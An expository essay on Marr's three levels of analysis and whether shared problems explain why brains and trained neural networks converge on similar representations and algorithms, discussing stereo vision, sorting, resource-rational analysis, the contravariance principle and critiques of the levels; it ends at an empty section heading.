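# Marr's three levels of analysis and why different systems arrive at similar solutions

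## Marr's three levels and the question of convergence

David Marr (1945–1980) was a British neuroscientist who worked on vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He argued that fully understanding an information-processing system, such as a brain or a pocket calculator, requires describing the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Cognitive scientists call these Marr's three levels of analysis. Marr devised them to study vision, but researchers have since also used them to explain why artificial neural networks and animal brains sometimes encode visual input in similar ways, despite having very little in common physically. Many researchers explain the similarity at the first level, arguing that both systems face the same problem and that it has few good solutions. How good this explanation is depends on exactly what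 the systems share.

### What Marr opposed

In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision*, Marr (1982) recounts the early study of single nerve cells and admits that he at first shared the excitement about it. Physiologists had learned to record from single cells by about 1940, and the technique led to major discoveries in the 1950s and 1960s. Horace Barlow found cells in the frog's retina that fire most strongly when a small dark disc jiggles in front of the eye. The same disc makes an intact frog turn and snap at it, and Barlow interpreted the cells as "bug detectors". By 1972 he had stated as a dogma that describing the signals single nerve cells send to one another, and how they respond, is enough to explain how the nervous system functions. Marr's first theory, from 1969, treated the cerebellum as a memory for motor skills in which each of 15 million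 large neurons could learn more than 200 patterns.

Marr was disappointed that the theory, even if true, did not help anyone program a mechanical arm. He had the same complaint about the "grandmother cell", an imaginary neuron that fires only when its owner sees her grandmother. Finding one would prove that such cells exist, but it would not explain why a brain would need one or how to build one from the cells that send it signals. Programmers at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which Marr joined in the 1970s, were discovering how hard it is to find the edges of an object in a photograph. Those edges often do not show up as changes in brightness, and any textured surface produces many irrelevant ones. Physiologists who had already recorded from edge-detecting cells had not suspected that finding edges was difficult. Marr wrote that studying perception through neurons alone is like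 studying bird flight through feathers alone, because feathers and the shapes of wings make sense only after one understands aerodynamics.

### The cash register

Marr's worked example of the three levels is the cash register in a supermarket. At the computational level one states what the machine does and why that is the right thing to do. It adds. The reason lies in what customers and shopkeepers expect of a bill:

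1. Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing together with something costs the same as the something.
2. The order in which the goods reach the cashier makes no difference.
3. Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each pile separately makes no difference either.
4. Buying an item and returning it for a refund leaves the customer having spent zero.

Multiplication fails because buying nothing would reduce the whole bill to zero. Marr concludes that the four rules define addition, so a machine that has to obey them has to add. Strictly, though, the rules are the axioms of a commutative group, and many operations satisfy them. A till that rolls over from 999 to 0, for example, obeys all four. Singling out ordinary addition requires a further fact, such as that *n* items at a penny each always cost *n* pence. The rule about piles then forces the right total for any two whole-number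 prices. This matters for arguments about convergence, because a list of constraints can seem to pick out one solution when it only picks out a family of them.

At the algorithmic level, one chooses a representation and a series of steps. Marr defined a representation as a formal system that makes certain information explicit. Thirty-seven is 37 in decimal notation, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Powers of ten are easy to recognize in decimal notation but hard to recognize in binary, and the opposite is true of powers of two. Multiplication is difficult in Roman numerals. With decimal digits, the register can add the rightmost column first and carry whenever the sum exceeds nine. Other procedures would also work, some faster and some more tolerant of small errors.

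The implementation level concerns the physical parts, such as the gears in an old cash register or the transistors in a newer one. A child who adds on paper, carrying digits as she goes, may be following the same algorithm as the transistors. Marr also mentions a machine built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that plays tic-tac-toe by the standard unbeatable method.

The levels constrain one another a little. A brain has roughly ten thousand times as many connections as cells, whereas a conventional computer has about as many connections as logic gates, so parallel algorithms suit the brain better. But Marr describes the coupling as loose, with "a wide choice available at each level". An account of convergence based on his levels therefore has to explain why different systems end up with similar solutions when many others are available.

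### The neglected "why"

Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) complain in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* that most commentators keep the "what" of the computational level and drop the "why", which reduces the level to naming a mathematical function. Marr also included facts about the system's surroundings that limit which functions could do the job.

Their example is the control of eye movements. A group of cells in the brainstem receives signals about the eye's velocity and has to put out signals about its position. The cells compute an integral, adding up velocity over time, because a real eye's position is its starting position plus the integral of its velocity. A circuit that multiplied or factorised instead would send the eye to the wrong place. In cats, monkeys and goldfish, the circuit for horizontal movements seems to occupy the same two clusters of cells,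 though common ancestry could explain that just as well as the common problem.

The convergence argument rests on this second half of the computational level. Observing that two systems both integrate only describes them, but showing that any system that steers an eye from velocity signals must integrate gives a reason to expect the same of a third system that nobody has yet examined. Tomaso Poggio, Marr's closest collaborator, made the point in terms of missing information. He wrote in *Marr's Approach to Vision* (1981) that many problems in vision have no definite answer until one adds general facts about the physical world, such as that most things are solid and that only one of them can be in a given place at a given time. Marr and Poggio built their theory of stereo vision on such facts.

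### Four levels in 1976

The scheme originally had four levels. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, recalls that it came out of long conversations with Marr in the spring of 1976. Poggio had just written a paper with the biologist Werner Reichardt on the fly's visual system, which distinguished cells and circuits, algorithms, and the behaviour of the whole animal. Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (Marr and Poggio, May 1976) lists the four levels as computation, algorithm, mechanism (such as adders, multipliers and memories) and hardware (transistors, neurons and synapses). Marr's later three-level scheme treats everything physical as one level, and his paper *Representing Visual Information* uses only two levels, the what-and-why and the how. Poggio thinks any complete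 list of levels is somewhat arbitrary.

Marr (1976) says in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* that the problem determines the computation, the hardware largely determines the mechanisms, and the algorithm depends on both the computation and the available mechanisms. His example is the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into its component frequencies. The mathematics is the same however one carries it out, but someone with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers will use the fast Fourier transform, which is serial, while someone with a laser and photographic plates will use a parallel optical method.

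The two devices solve the same problem with the same computation, but they use different algorithms because their machinery differs. Applied to a brain and a computer chip, the remark gives us reason to expect a shared computation but not a shared algorithm. If anything, it suggests that very different hardware will lead to different algorithms. A researcher who claims that brains and artificial networks converge on an algorithm therefore needs the extra premise that the problem narrows the choice so much that the difference in hardware hardly matters. Marr thought that the computations behind perception depend more on the problem than on the hardware, but that claim does not cover algorithms. In 1976 he called the top level the most important and the most neglected. In 1981 Poggio kept only the point about neglect, saying that Marr had stressed the level because others had ignored it.

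### Multiple realisability

Multiple realisability is the possibility that different mechanisms carry out the same function or algorithm. Polger's *Multiple Realizability* (2024) traces the idea to Hilary Putnam, who argued in 1967 that mammals, reptiles and molluscs can all be hungry or in pain, although their brains differ so much that they are unlikely to share a single kind of brain state. Polger's example is memory, for which humans rely on the hippocampus and bees on a quite different structure, the mushroom bodies. Richard Cooper and David Peebles, in their entry on levels of analysis in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, find that multiple realisability holds between every pair of neighbouring levels. For example, someone who has to choose the option with the highest expected value might calculate all the expected values and compare them, look only at the likeliest outcome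 of each option, or imagine a few possible outcomes and take the average. Any of these procedures could run on neurons or silicon.

None of this strictly contradicts convergence, because systems may all end up using the same solution even when many are possible. How often nature uses several is an empirical question, and Polger reports growing doubt that it happens as widely as philosophers once assumed. One disputed case involves ferrets whose optic nerves experimenters had redirected to the auditory cortex. The animals could still see to some extent, which looked like hearing tissue doing the work of sight. Sceptics replied that the rewired ferrets saw much worse than normal ones, and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex, so the supposedly different mechanism was partly turning into the usual one.

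### Artificial neural networks

Much of the recent evidence comes from artificial neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function that a computer evaluates in stages. It consists of units arranged in layers, and each unit holds a number called its activation. In the simplest design, a unit multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear rule to the sum, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The first layer receives the input, for example the brightness values of a photograph, and the last layer gives the output, for example a probability for each of a thousand labels.

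Nobody sets the weights by hand. They start at random values, and training changes them step by step so as to improve a training objective, such as accuracy in predicting the next word of a text. The basic rule is gradient descent,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together, $L$ for the error, $\nabla L$ for the direction in which the error grows fastest and $\eta$ for the size of the step. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four ingredients of such a system: the architecture (how many units there are and how they connect), the data, the task as the objective expresses it, and the learning rule with its random starting point. Engineers choose all four, and none of them is a procedure for recognising dogs. Whatever procedure the finished network follows came out of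 the training. This is close to the reason why Poggio wanted to add learning and evolution to the list of levels, above computation.

### The puzzle, and four things that can converge

Simon and colleagues review considerable evidence that trained networks often develop similar internal representations despite all this freedom. This happens among networks that start from different random weights, have different architectures, or learn from different collections of photographs. It even happens to some extent between networks for images and networks for text, and the similarity grows as the models get larger and better. Some artificial representations also resemble recordings from brains, though how closely is disputed. Simon and colleagues compare all this to convergent evolution, in which species with similar problems arrive at similar solutions. They add that nobody yet knows how far the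 trend extends, and that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how it is measured.

"Similar" can mean at least four things here, and they are easily confused. Two systems share an *input–output function* if they give the same output for every input, and they share a *representation* if they encode their inputs in the same way. A decimal and a binary adding machine share an input–output function but not a representation. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) write a network's representation at a given layer as a table of activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. Comparing two such tables requires deciding which differences to ignore. Most measures ignore the order of the units because it is usually arbitrary, but researchers disagree about how much else to ignore.

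Two systems share an *algorithm* if they go through the same steps. A common representation does not guarantee this: of two clerks who both write decimal digits, one may add the columns and carry while the other counts up from the larger number. And they share a *physical circuit* if corresponding parts with corresponding connections do the same jobs. Marr's child and the cash register may have the first three in common, but certainly not the fourth. (When researchers compare a network's circuits with a brain's, they match units and weights with neurons and synapses. The chip that runs the network does not enter into it.)

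The first kind of sharing is the least interesting, because if a task specifies the correct output for every input, any two systems that perform it correctly have the same input–output function by definition. The other three kinds need an explanation, and agreement in behaviour cannot establish any of them. Klabunde and colleagues point out that two networks with the same outputs may or may not have similar representations, although networks with different outputs must have different representations at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference.

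Real systems only approximate their tasks. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) gives an example using pairs of networks that had different training histories and then went through the same further training. At the end, the two groups averaged 98.6 and 98.5 per cent accuracy, but the members of a pair still disagreed on 2.74 per cent of individual cases, and a score for the trace of their different histories in their representations remained clearly above zero. With error rates of about 1.4 and 1.5 per cent, two networks can disagree on at most 2.9 per cent of the same inputs. So although the task had made these networks agree on correct answers, they must have made nearly all their mistakes on different inputs.

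Different systems can also have input–output functions that are more alike than their stated task seems to require, and this similarity needs explaining too. Simon and colleagues cite image generators of different designs that produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, although nobody had specified which picture should go with which noise.

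## How a shared problem could explain a shared solution

The argument from a shared problem to a shared solution has three premises:

1. Two systems face the same problem, in worlds that are alike in every way that bears on it.
2. Both systems solve the problem well.
3. Few kinds of system can solve it well, and those few are alike in some respect, such as their representations or the steps they follow.

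If all three premises hold, the two systems are probably alike in that respect, whatever they are made of. The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to dispute one of them, and the third is the most open to challenge. Marr's own work on stereo vision gives a reason to doubt it.

### One theory of stereo vision, two algorithms

The two eyes see a scene from different places, so a nearby object appears at slightly different positions in the two images. Vision scientists call this difference disparity, and a brain that can measure it can estimate depth. To measure it, the brain must first work out which spots in the two images show the same piece of surface. *Cooperative Computation of Stereo Disparity* (Marr and Poggio, 1976) illustrates the difficulty with four dots in each eye's view. Any dot on the left could match any dot on the right, so there are 16 possible pairs, and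 only four are correct. People can still see depth in random-dot stereograms, which are pairs of images that look like meaningless speckle to either eye alone, so they must be able to match the dots without recognising any objects first.

Marr and Poggio derived two rules from facts about the physical world. A point on a surface is in only one place at a time, so each item in an image should get at most one disparity (uniqueness). Matter forms cohesive objects, and the variations in their surfaces are usually small compared with their distance from the viewer, so disparity should change gradually except at the edges of objects (continuity). The same facts limit what a system can usefully match. When a goldfish swims in a bowl, many points in the image get some of their light from the fish and some from the glass, so they don't correspond to a single place in the world. A sharp change in brightness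 usually comes from only one of the two, so it is better to match.

Their first algorithm is a network with a cell for every combination of position and disparity. To begin with, a cell is on if the two images contain a pair of dots that fits it, whether or not the pair is correct. Each cell then updates its state over and over by the rule

$$C^{(n+1)}_{xyd}=\sigma\Big(\sum_{S}C^{(n)}-\varepsilon\sum_{O}C^{(n)}+C^{(0)}_{xyd}\Big).$$

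Here $C^{(n)}_{xyd}$ is the state of the cell for position $(x,y)$ and disparity $d$ after $n$ rounds. The first sum runs over nearby cells with the same disparity, which support the cell because of continuity. The second sum runs over cells on the same two lines of sight, which compete with it because of uniqueness, and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the competition. The function $\sigma$ switches the cell on if the total is high enough. On one random-dot stereogram, the network started out disorganised and settled within 14 rounds on the correct shape, stepped like an upside-down wedding cake.

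Three years later, *A computational theory of human stereo vision* (Marr and Poggio, 1979) kept both rules but replaced the network. False pairs become rarer when a system considers fewer disparities, either by searching a narrower range or by measuring more coarsely. The new algorithm filters both images at several degrees of blur and marks the places that roughly correspond to edges. In the blurriest versions the edges are far apart, so a match is usually unambiguous even over a fairly wide range. These rough matches guide the eyes inwards or outwards until the sharper versions nearly line up, and the sharper versions then give precise disparities. A memory holds the results while the eyes move around the scene.

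The reasons for the change came from human perception. The first algorithm can in principle do without eye movements, but people seem to need them. Some people can still fuse a stereogram when one image is 15 per cent larger than the other, and people tolerate severe blurring of one image, which suggests that coarse and fine channels work independently. People can also fuse two images only over a small range of disparities (6 to 18 minutes of arc), which would be odd if the brain had a powerful way to eliminate false matches. Marr and Poggio add that nobody had shown any algorithm of the older, cooperative type working on natural images.

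Marr remarks in *The Philosophy and the Approach* that the computational theory stayed the same and only the algorithm changed. He could tell the two algorithms apart because different algorithms fail in different ways at their limits. The physical facts determined what counts as a correct match but allowed at least two ways of finding one. The two algorithms also use different representations. The first needs many cells, each with a sharp preference for one disparity out of a wide range, while the second needs only a few coarse categories in each channel. In the summer of 1976, Marr had written that the brain might use the cooperative network or might need only simpler serial scanning.

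The two algorithms support Marr's view that the levels are only loosely coupled. This is a problem for anyone who cites him to support convergence, because a shared problem alone is not enough to predict a shared algorithm.

The first two premises can fail as well. In a later chapter of *Vision*, *In Defense of the Approach*, Marr imagines an objector who suggests that neurons might have no easy way to carry out the best theory of a problem and might use a "poor man's version" instead. Marr replies that this has probably happened already. A computer can recover an object's shape from its shading in simple cases by solving equations, but people are bad at the task and may rely on simplistic assumptions that are often false. If so, the brain either solves a different problem from the computer or solves the same one poorly.

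The description of a problem can also be too broad. Marr's example is flight. A bird and a Boeing 747 both get their lift from an airfoil, while a gnat stays up by "treading air" in turbulence. The bird resembles the aeroplane because both fly at a certain size and speed, a constraint that a list of things that fly would not reveal.

### What a speed limit rules out

An obvious fix is to add more constraints. Brains have to answer quickly, with limited energy and memory, and perhaps only one algorithm can do so. Sorting, a standard problem in computer science, illustrates how much such limits narrow the choice of algorithm. Suppose the task is to put 1,000 cards, each with a different number, in order. Every correct method ends with the same row of cards, so the methods differ only below the computational level.

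Bubble sort goes along the row again and again, comparing neighbours and swapping any two that are in the wrong order. In its plainest form it makes 999 comparisons on the first pass, 998 on the second and so on, for a total of 499,500. Merge sort splits the pile in half, sorts each half in the same way and merges the sorted halves. It takes ten rounds of halving to get from 1,000 cards down to single cards, and the merging in each round takes fewer than 1,000 comparisons, so the total is below 10,000. No method that works by comparing pairs can do much better. The cards can start in $1000!$ different orders, and $k$ yes-or-no comparisons can tell apart at most $2^k$ of them, so in the worst case any such method needs at least

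$$\log_2(1000!)\approx 8{,}530$$

comparisons.

A limit of 20,000 comparisons therefore rules out bubble sort but leaves merge sort and several others. One of these is binary insertion, which takes the cards one at a time and finds each card's place in the sorted row by repeatedly halving the stretch where it could belong. In the worst case it needs 8,977 comparisons, the same as merge sort, so no limit on comparisons could separate the two. Yet partway through the job the cards are arranged very differently. Merge sort has many short sorted runs, while binary insertion has one long sorted row and an untouched pile.

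Other limits do separate them. Binary insertion has to shift cards to make room, about 250,000 times on average, which rules it out where moving a card is slow. Merge sort in its usual form needs room for a second copy of the cards, which rules it out where memory is short. On a machine with a row of 1,000 cells that can all compare themselves with a neighbour at the same time, a close relative of bubble sort finishes within 1,000 rounds. Merge sort, making one comparison at a time, would take nearly nine times as long, so the same deadline can rule out different algorithms on different hardware.

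### Resource-rational analysis

Cognitive scientists have a method for bringing such limits into Marr's scheme. Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015), in *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, place them between the computational and algorithmic levels, and advise researchers to define the problem and its ideal solution without any limits first. The next step is to propose a set of basic mental operations with a cost for each, and the third is to work out which algorithm built from those operations makes the best trade between accuracy and cost. Finally the researcher compares the prediction with what people do, and revises the problem or the operations if it fails. In symbols, the best sequence of operations $c$ is the one that maximises

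$$\mathrm{VOC}(c)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[Q(s,a)\mid B]\Big]-\mathrm{cost}(c),$$

where VOC stands for the value of computation, $B$ for the beliefs the agent ends up with after computing, and $Q(s,a)$ for the reward it can expect from action $a$ in situation $s$. Computing pays only as long as it improves the eventual choice by more than it costs.

Suppose that on each trial one of two boxes holds a prize worth 1, and that it is the left box 70 per cent of the time. Someone who always picks the left box wins 0.70 on average. Now suppose a mind can only imagine possible outcomes one at a time and go with the majority. If it imagines one outcome, it picks the left box 70 per cent of the time and wins 0.58 on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 0.50 for a blind guess. Imagining three outcomes raises the average to about 0.61. The first outcome adds 0.08 and the next two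 add only 0.034 between them, so if the effort of imagining each outcome is equivalent to losing 0.03, the best policy is to stop at one. Psychologists call choosing an option about as often as it wins probability matching, and have often treated it as a mistake. Griffiths and colleagues report a fuller analysis by Edward Vul and others, in which the best number of outcomes to imagine was surprisingly close to one across a wide range of realistic assumptions about the time or effort each takes.

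Resource constraints can thus single out one algorithm when many would solve the problem. But this means that two systems need to share their constraints as well as their problem to converge. A brain has limited energy and slow cells. A trained network has a fixed number of units and layers, and its training objective may not penalize activity. We would expect the two to settle on the same algorithm only if it were best under both sets of constraints.

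The method also leaves researchers a lot of freedom. Lieder and Griffiths (2019), in *Resource-rational analysis*, note that infinitely many mechanisms can produce any given observation, and they hope that resource limits will narrow the field. They will, but a researcher who can revise both the problem and the limits after seeing the data can probably make almost any mechanism come out as the best. A constraint explains a resemblance much more convincingly if someone measured the constraint independently before looking for the resemblance, for example by recording how much energy a circuit uses. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (2026) adds the two constraints in its title to the study of recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another so that activity can persist. Its premise is that many solutions are compatible with a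 given task, which leaves open why biology uses the ones it does.

### The contravariance principle

The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins put the emphasis on the difficulty of the task. Their contravariance principle, from Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, is that the harder a task is, the fewer and more alike its solutions are. (Two quantities are contravariant if one goes down as the other goes up.) They define task A as harder than task B if every system that solves A can also solve B. If $\mathrm{Sol}(A)$ is the set of systems that solve A, then

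$$A \text{ is harder than } B \quad\text{if}\quad \mathrm{Sol}(A)\subseteq \mathrm{Sol}(B).$$

The solutions to the harder task are thus a subset of the solutions to the easier one. Their example of an easy task is telling two simple shapes apart on a plain grey background, which many different networks can do. Far fewer can sort photographs of real scenes into a thousand categories, and a primate's visual system handles scenes at least as varied. A network that can do the harder task is therefore more likely to resemble the primate's visual system.

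Cao and Yamins call the principle a tautology, because more constraints mean fewer systems that satisfy them, but they defend it as useful advice. Neuroscientists usually reduce a task to its simplest version, study that thoroughly and then move on to harder versions. If the principle is right, this is a mistake, because a reduced task has many dissimilar solutions, and a model that fits the data may have nothing else in common with the brain. Cao and Yamins recommend training networks on the difficult, realistic task from the start, and testing animals on it too, even if the networks then score worse. They also mention the alternative of shrinking the network until it is only just big enough for the task, and cite the fruit fly, which steers with a small and apparently near-optimal circuit.

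They do not expect every brain system to have a counterpart in a trained network. Evolution works with different materials and under developmental limits, some traits spread by chance, and some persist only because a lineage cannot easily change them. Cao and Yamins distinguish four possible histories:

| Case | Kinds of solution that are possible | What evolution produced | Should a trained network resemble the brain? |
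|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | One, which only one lineage could reach | That one | Yes |
| Convergent | One | The same kind in several distant lineages | Yes |
| Contingent | Several | Only one of them | No |
| Multiple | Several | Several | No |

A biologist surveying living animals sees a single solution in both the unique and the contingent case, and cannot tell from the survey alone whether others were possible. Training a network is a fresh attempt at the problem. If the network reaches a solution quite unlike the brain's, then either the brain's solution was an accident of history or the network had a different problem to solve. The "yes" for the unique case seems too generous, though. If only one lineage could reach the solution because of the genes it started with, we can't infer anything about a network, which has no genes.

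### Fewer solutions need not be more alike

The definition cannot rank most pairs of tasks. A system that plays chess cannot necessarily translate French, and vice versa, so neither task counts as harder. Even the photograph example fits the definition only loosely, because a network with a thousand labels for everyday objects has no output for "square" or "circle" until someone retrains its last layer. The simplest way to guarantee that one task is harder than another is to require the same system to do the easier task and something else as well.

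The size of a solution set is also unclear. A network's weights can vary continuously, so a task with any solutions usually has infinitely many, and a subset of an infinite set can also be infinite. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) acknowledge that the original notions of difficulty and size were not mathematically specific, and they prove theorems from more precise ones.

Having fewer solutions also doesn't guarantee that they are more alike. Suppose that one number describes each solution, such as the share of its units that are active at any moment, and that an easy task has five solutions, at 0, 5, 5, 5 and 10. They form ten pairs. Three pairs have no distance between them, six are 5 apart and one is 10 apart, so the average distance is 40/10 = 4. A harder task then eliminates the three in the middle and leaves only 0 and 10. The new set lies inside the old one, as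 the definition requires, but the average distance has risen from 4 to 10. Nesting guarantees that the largest distance cannot grow, but it guarantees nothing about the distance between two solutions drawn at random, which is what a comparison between a brain and a network amounts to. To conclude that the remaining solutions are more alike, one has to show that they form a single cluster, and that depends on the task.

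Averaging over solutions also assumes that a system is equally likely to arrive at any of them, but training favors some solutions over others. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained 40 recurrent networks on a simple task. Each network received two noisy signals and a cue, and had to output the running total of whichever signal the cue selected. Although the networks started from different random weights, at four different scales, all 40 found essentially the same solution. They stored the total as a position along a line of resting states, with a separate line for each cue. Qian and Pehlevan then trained further networks with a penalty for activity that could be used to predict the activity of the earlier ones. These networks also learned the task, but their activity oscillated instead of resting on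 any such line. Across the paper's three tasks, such alternative solutions sometimes did better than the standard ones under difficult or unfamiliar conditions.

This is a problem for inferring that a task constrains its solution from the fact that different systems converge on it. The task was the reduced kind that Cao and Yamins warn against, and it had other solutions, but ordinary training found the same one every time. The networks converged because gradient descent is biased towards simple solutions. If a brain's way of learning has a different bias, it could reach a different solution to the same task.

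Networks trained on the same task can arrive at solutions that share some features and differ in others. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes networks that learned different internal structures in different runs, even though the task and training objective were the same. The group of units behind the slow theta rhythm stayed largely independent of the rest across runs, while the relations among the faster rhythms varied. The task probably constrains the theta group's independence more than it constrains those relations. A claim of convergence should therefore specify which feature converged, and a single training run cannot show which features the task fixes.

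### Rival explanations

In practice researchers often reason backwards, from an observed resemblance to a constraint that must have produced it. Cao and Yamins compare this to the discovery of the structure of DNA, as the philosopher Ronald Giere analysed it. Watson and Crick's model made a particular pattern of spots on an X-ray photograph very likely, and if the real structure had been much different, that pattern would have been very unlikely. Both halves are necessary. If $R$ is the resemblance and $C$ the hypothesis that the problem forced it, then

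$$\frac{P(C\mid R)}{P(\text{not }C\mid R)}=\frac{P(R\mid C)}{P(R\mid \text{not }C)}\times\frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not }C)}.$$

If a resemblance is 90 per cent likely with the constraint and 1 per cent likely without it, observing the resemblance multiplies the odds that the constraint is at work by 90. But at least five other things can produce a resemblance, and if one of them would have produced it 60 per cent of the time anyway, observing it multiplies those odds by only 1.5.

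Common ancestry is the most familiar alternative explanation for a shared solution, and it could account for the eye-movement circuit that cats, monkeys and goldfish seem to share. Researchers can control for it by comparing lineages that acquired an ability separately. Programs can also be similar because one borrowed ideas from another. *A cooperative algorithm for stereo matching and occlusion detection* describes a later program in which neighbouring matches support each other and matches along the same line of sight compete, much as in Marr and Poggio's 1976 network. Its designers took the assumptions of uniqueness and continuity from Marr and Poggio, so the similarity is not evidence that stereo vision requires that design.

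The same worry applies to artificial networks, because their architecture may be copied from the brain. Cao and Yamins point out that the networks that best predict activity in the visual cortex came from engineers who wanted to win image-recognition contests and knew hardly anything about neuroscience. But they allow that neuroscience may have distantly inspired the designs those engineers used. A network built with the brain's arrangement of layers may resemble the brain before it has learned anything. Researchers can measure how much of the resemblance was present before learning by testing an untrained network with the same architecture.

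Two networks may also arrive at similar solutions because they share data. If they learn from the same collection of photographs, both may pick up its peculiarities, such as photographers' habit of putting the main object in the middle. If the collection counts as part of the problem, the shared problem does explain the similarity, but that problem is labelling the collection rather than seeing. Training the networks on separately gathered collections helps distinguish similarities due to shared data from those due to the problem of seeing.

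Researchers can create a resemblance through selection. Suppose that networks with no special relation to a brain score 0.20 on average on some similarity measure, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of 100 such networks will typically score about 0.32, and a laboratory that reports only that network will seem to have found a meaningful similarity. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the network on one set of recordings and scoring it on another. In other cases the selection is deliberate. An engineer at Hughes Research Laboratories built a silicon chip for Marr's group specifically to compute a formula for filtering an image, and Marr liked to point out that the retina computes the same formula.

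The last rival explanation is measurement artefact, in which the resemblance comes from the method of comparison. A common method predicts each neuron's response as a weighted sum of a network's units. With 1,000 units and only 500 images, some set of weights can usually reproduce any responses, even random noise, so the score is informative only on images not used in the fitting. Artefacts can also hide a resemblance. Qian and Pehlevan point out that a network could contain a complete copy of another network's solution and still score close to zero on several popular similarity measures if it also had enough strong activity unrelated to the task. They therefore measured how well the new network's activity predicted the old one's, because that comparison would still detect a hidden copy.

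## Objections to the three levels in cognitive science and neuroscience

A shared problem can explain why two systems are similar only if one description of the problem fits both, whatever they are made of. Marr's computational level is supposed to provide that description. Some researchers have questioned the division into levels all along, although Glennerster, in *Marr's vision*, thought that most researchers no longer did twenty-five years after *Vision* came out. Others have raised objections since then. If some of the critics' objections are right, the convergence argument lacks a well-defined problem for two systems to share.

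### Starting with the problem

Marr advised working out what problem the brain solves before looking at how it does so. Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, calls this advice simply wrong. Pillow, a Princeton neuroscientist who taught the levels for years, acknowledges a stake in the matter because he prefers research that starts from data. The advice has worked for fairly simple problems, such as locating a sound by comparing its arrival times at the two ears, but the problem of object recognition is hard even to state in a useful way. Marr's own analysis of vision began with zero-crossings, which mark where brightness changes most steeply, and built up to the "2½-D sketch", a map of the distance and orientation of each visible surface. Pillow considers both dead ends because systems that learn from large collections of examples have overtaken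 them.

Physiologists have found patterns of brain activity that no one had predicted by analyzing a problem the brain solves. Each grid cell fires whenever an animal is at one of a set of places that form a regular lattice. In hippocampal replay, cells that fired in sequence while an animal was running later repeat that sequence.

Pillow's article grew out of a debate at the University of Cambridge with Máté Lengyel, who wrote a companion piece in favour of the levels. Other defenders of Marr's advice point out that a recording explains little by itself. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017) notes that one circuit may generate several behaviours, so a complete account of the circuit can leave open what it is doing. Researchers also have to know which measurements need explaining. During a nerve impulse, physiologists can measure both the change in voltage across the cell membrane and the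 brief rise in sodium inside the cell, but according to *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, only the voltage change is part of what needs explaining.

*System-level brain modeling* also recommends starting with the problem, but warns that the problem is easy to get wrong. Its example is Marr and Poggio's 1976 stereo network, which assumes that every surface has a fixed orientation relative to the eye. Cells in the network support only neighbours with the same disparity. This suits a wall that faces the viewer but not a floor, whose disparity changes steadily with distance. The continuity rule itself allows for floors, because it requires only that disparity change gradually. The mistake is in the algorithm, and stating the problem separately makes it possible to notice.

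The order of discovery hardly matters for explaining convergence. A physiologist can find a type of cell by accident and ask afterwards whether the animal's problem required it. Pillow's point about object recognition is a more serious objection. When engineers train a network to label photographs, the labelled photographs replace a statement of the problem, and nobody has to explain what about objects and light makes one way of labelling better than another. Marr complained about programs that one must run to discover how they handle a new case, and a trained network is such a program. If the network turns out to resemble the visual cortex, saying that both face the same problem identifies the training task but doesn't yet explain what in the task forced the resemblance.

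### Whether the levels come apart

Pillow's second criticism is that it may be impossible to study the levels separately in brains. He quotes the vision scientist Tony Movshon, who said in a 2012 debate that Marr's separation is anathema to connectionists, the researchers who explain thinking by the connections among many simple units. If "the connection is the computation", one can't describe the computation without describing the connections.

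Trained networks seem to support this. A convolutional network applies the same small group of weights at every position in a picture, so if it can detect a pattern in one corner, it can detect it in the others. Its wiring gives it this ability before any training. Pillow also cites the philosopher Corey Maley, who argues that in analogue computation the algorithm and the implementation are a single level. Someone could add three and four by pouring three litres of water and then four litres into an empty tank and reading off the depth. This involves no digits or carrying, and it is hard to separate the procedure from the water. But two electric currents that meet at a junction add in much the same way, so some description covers both the tank and the junction without mentioning water.

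Bechtel and Shagrir base their reply on descriptions of this kind, which they call design principles. A design principle is a way of organising parts that has the same effect in many different materials. In one of their examples, two components inhibit each other. When the first is active, it suppresses the second, which then can't inhibit the first, so the first stays active. John Tyson and colleagues often found this arrangement in gene-regulating networks, and their models showed that it can work as a switch that needs a strong signal to turn on and stays on until the signal has dropped much lower. If it turns on at 10 and off at 4, for example, a signal around 7 leaves it as it was. The result holds for a broad range of settings and does not depend on what the components are. Bechtel and Shagrir think Marr had this sort of knowledge in mind at the algorithmic level. In an example from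 the brain, a hub region with two-way links to two other regions can keep distant regions firing in step despite the time signals take to travel.

None of this requires researchers to study the levels in isolation. Bechtel and Shagrir expect findings at each level to limit the possibilities at the others, and *Marr's Attacks* argues that Marr himself was trying to integrate them. It offers Spaun, a large simulated brain, as an example of how to do so.

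A design principle that works in both genes and neurons is a good candidate for something different systems could converge on. But the models show only that mutual inhibition is enough to make a switch, and two components that activate each other can also make one. Predicting convergence would require an argument that a switch needs one particular arrangement, and design principles don't usually come with such an argument.

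If Movshon is right that the connections are part of the computation, then engineers supply part of a network's solution when they choose its architecture, and only the part the network learns can count as convergence.

### Two meanings of "level"

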